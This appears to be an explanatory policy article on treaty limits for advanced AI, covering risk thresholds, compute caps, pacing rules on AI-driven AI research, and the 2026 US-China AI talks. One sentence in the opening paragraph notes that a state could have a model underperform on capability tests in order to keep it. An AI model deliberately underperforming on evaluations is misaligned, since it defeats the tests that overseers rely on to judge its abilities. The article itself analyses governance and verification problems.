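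Others would define the limit by risk. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Cass-Beggs and co-authors propose a "tolerable" level of risk, above which only an international joint laboratory could develop a model, and a higher "unacceptable" level, above which nobody could. These limits would address the risk directly, and better algorithms would not make them obsolete. But the two governments would have to agree on what each test showed, and a state that wanted to keep a model could have it underperform on the tests. Governments could also dispute a chip count, but inspectors would at least be able to see the chips.

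A treaty can combine compute limits with capability tests. MIRI's draft uses the operation count to decide which training runs need approval, and lets the technical body stop a run if tests find dangerous abilities. A wrong test result could do less harm in that role because it would not allow unlimited training.

The pacing proposals of 2026 would control the speed of AI development, especially companies' use of AI to build more capable AI. They include Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to build its successors, and a cap suggested in California on the share of a company's computing power used by AI systems doing AI research. *A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would combine limits on self-improving AI systems with licences for developers.

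Faster algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute cap fail, and these limits target a likely cause of it. They would also be far less burdensome than a halt. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of the American lead. A halt lasting years would need China's agreement and eventually everyone else's.

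Between states, however, a pacing rule would be harder to verify than a cap. Inspectors can count chips, but a government cannot easily tell from outside whether a rival's new model has spent the past month writing training code. To check the share of compute used for AI research, inspectors would have to know what every large group of chips was doing and agree on what counts as AI research. A pacing rule might therefore work sooner as a domestic law, or as a company commitment checked by outside evaluators, than as a treaty. It would slow the approach to a dangerous model but would not set a point where development must stop.

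### What governments have discussed

No published account of an official negotiation up to 21 November 2026 mentions a compute figure. The closest thing to a forum for discussing one is the dialogue between the United States and China. The two governments discussed AI in their trade consultations for the first time in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title did not signal talks about a ban like MIRI's.

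Before the November round of talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed four agenda items, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. None of these requires either side to restrict training, though shared testing methods could one day support a capability limit.

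Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nothing published suggests that the guardrails will include a compute limit, though they could, and private talks may have gone further than the public record.

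Experts interviewed by the US broadcaster Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a system for reporting incidents but not to reach a broad agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. That threshold would be based on harm or unauthorised access. A shared compute threshold would need similar domestic rules in both countries, plus inspections that neither government has publicly offered.

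Chip policy is also moving away from what a compute treaty would require. The MIRI draft would generally approve chip sales between members, on the reasoning that chips are safer where inspectors can track them. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own supply. The more chips China makes itself, the less a treaty can rely on counting chips at a few foreign factories, and the more it will depend on inspectors inside China.

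In a July 2026 version of their draft, Scher and colleagues acknowledged again that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. Trump and Xi may next discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
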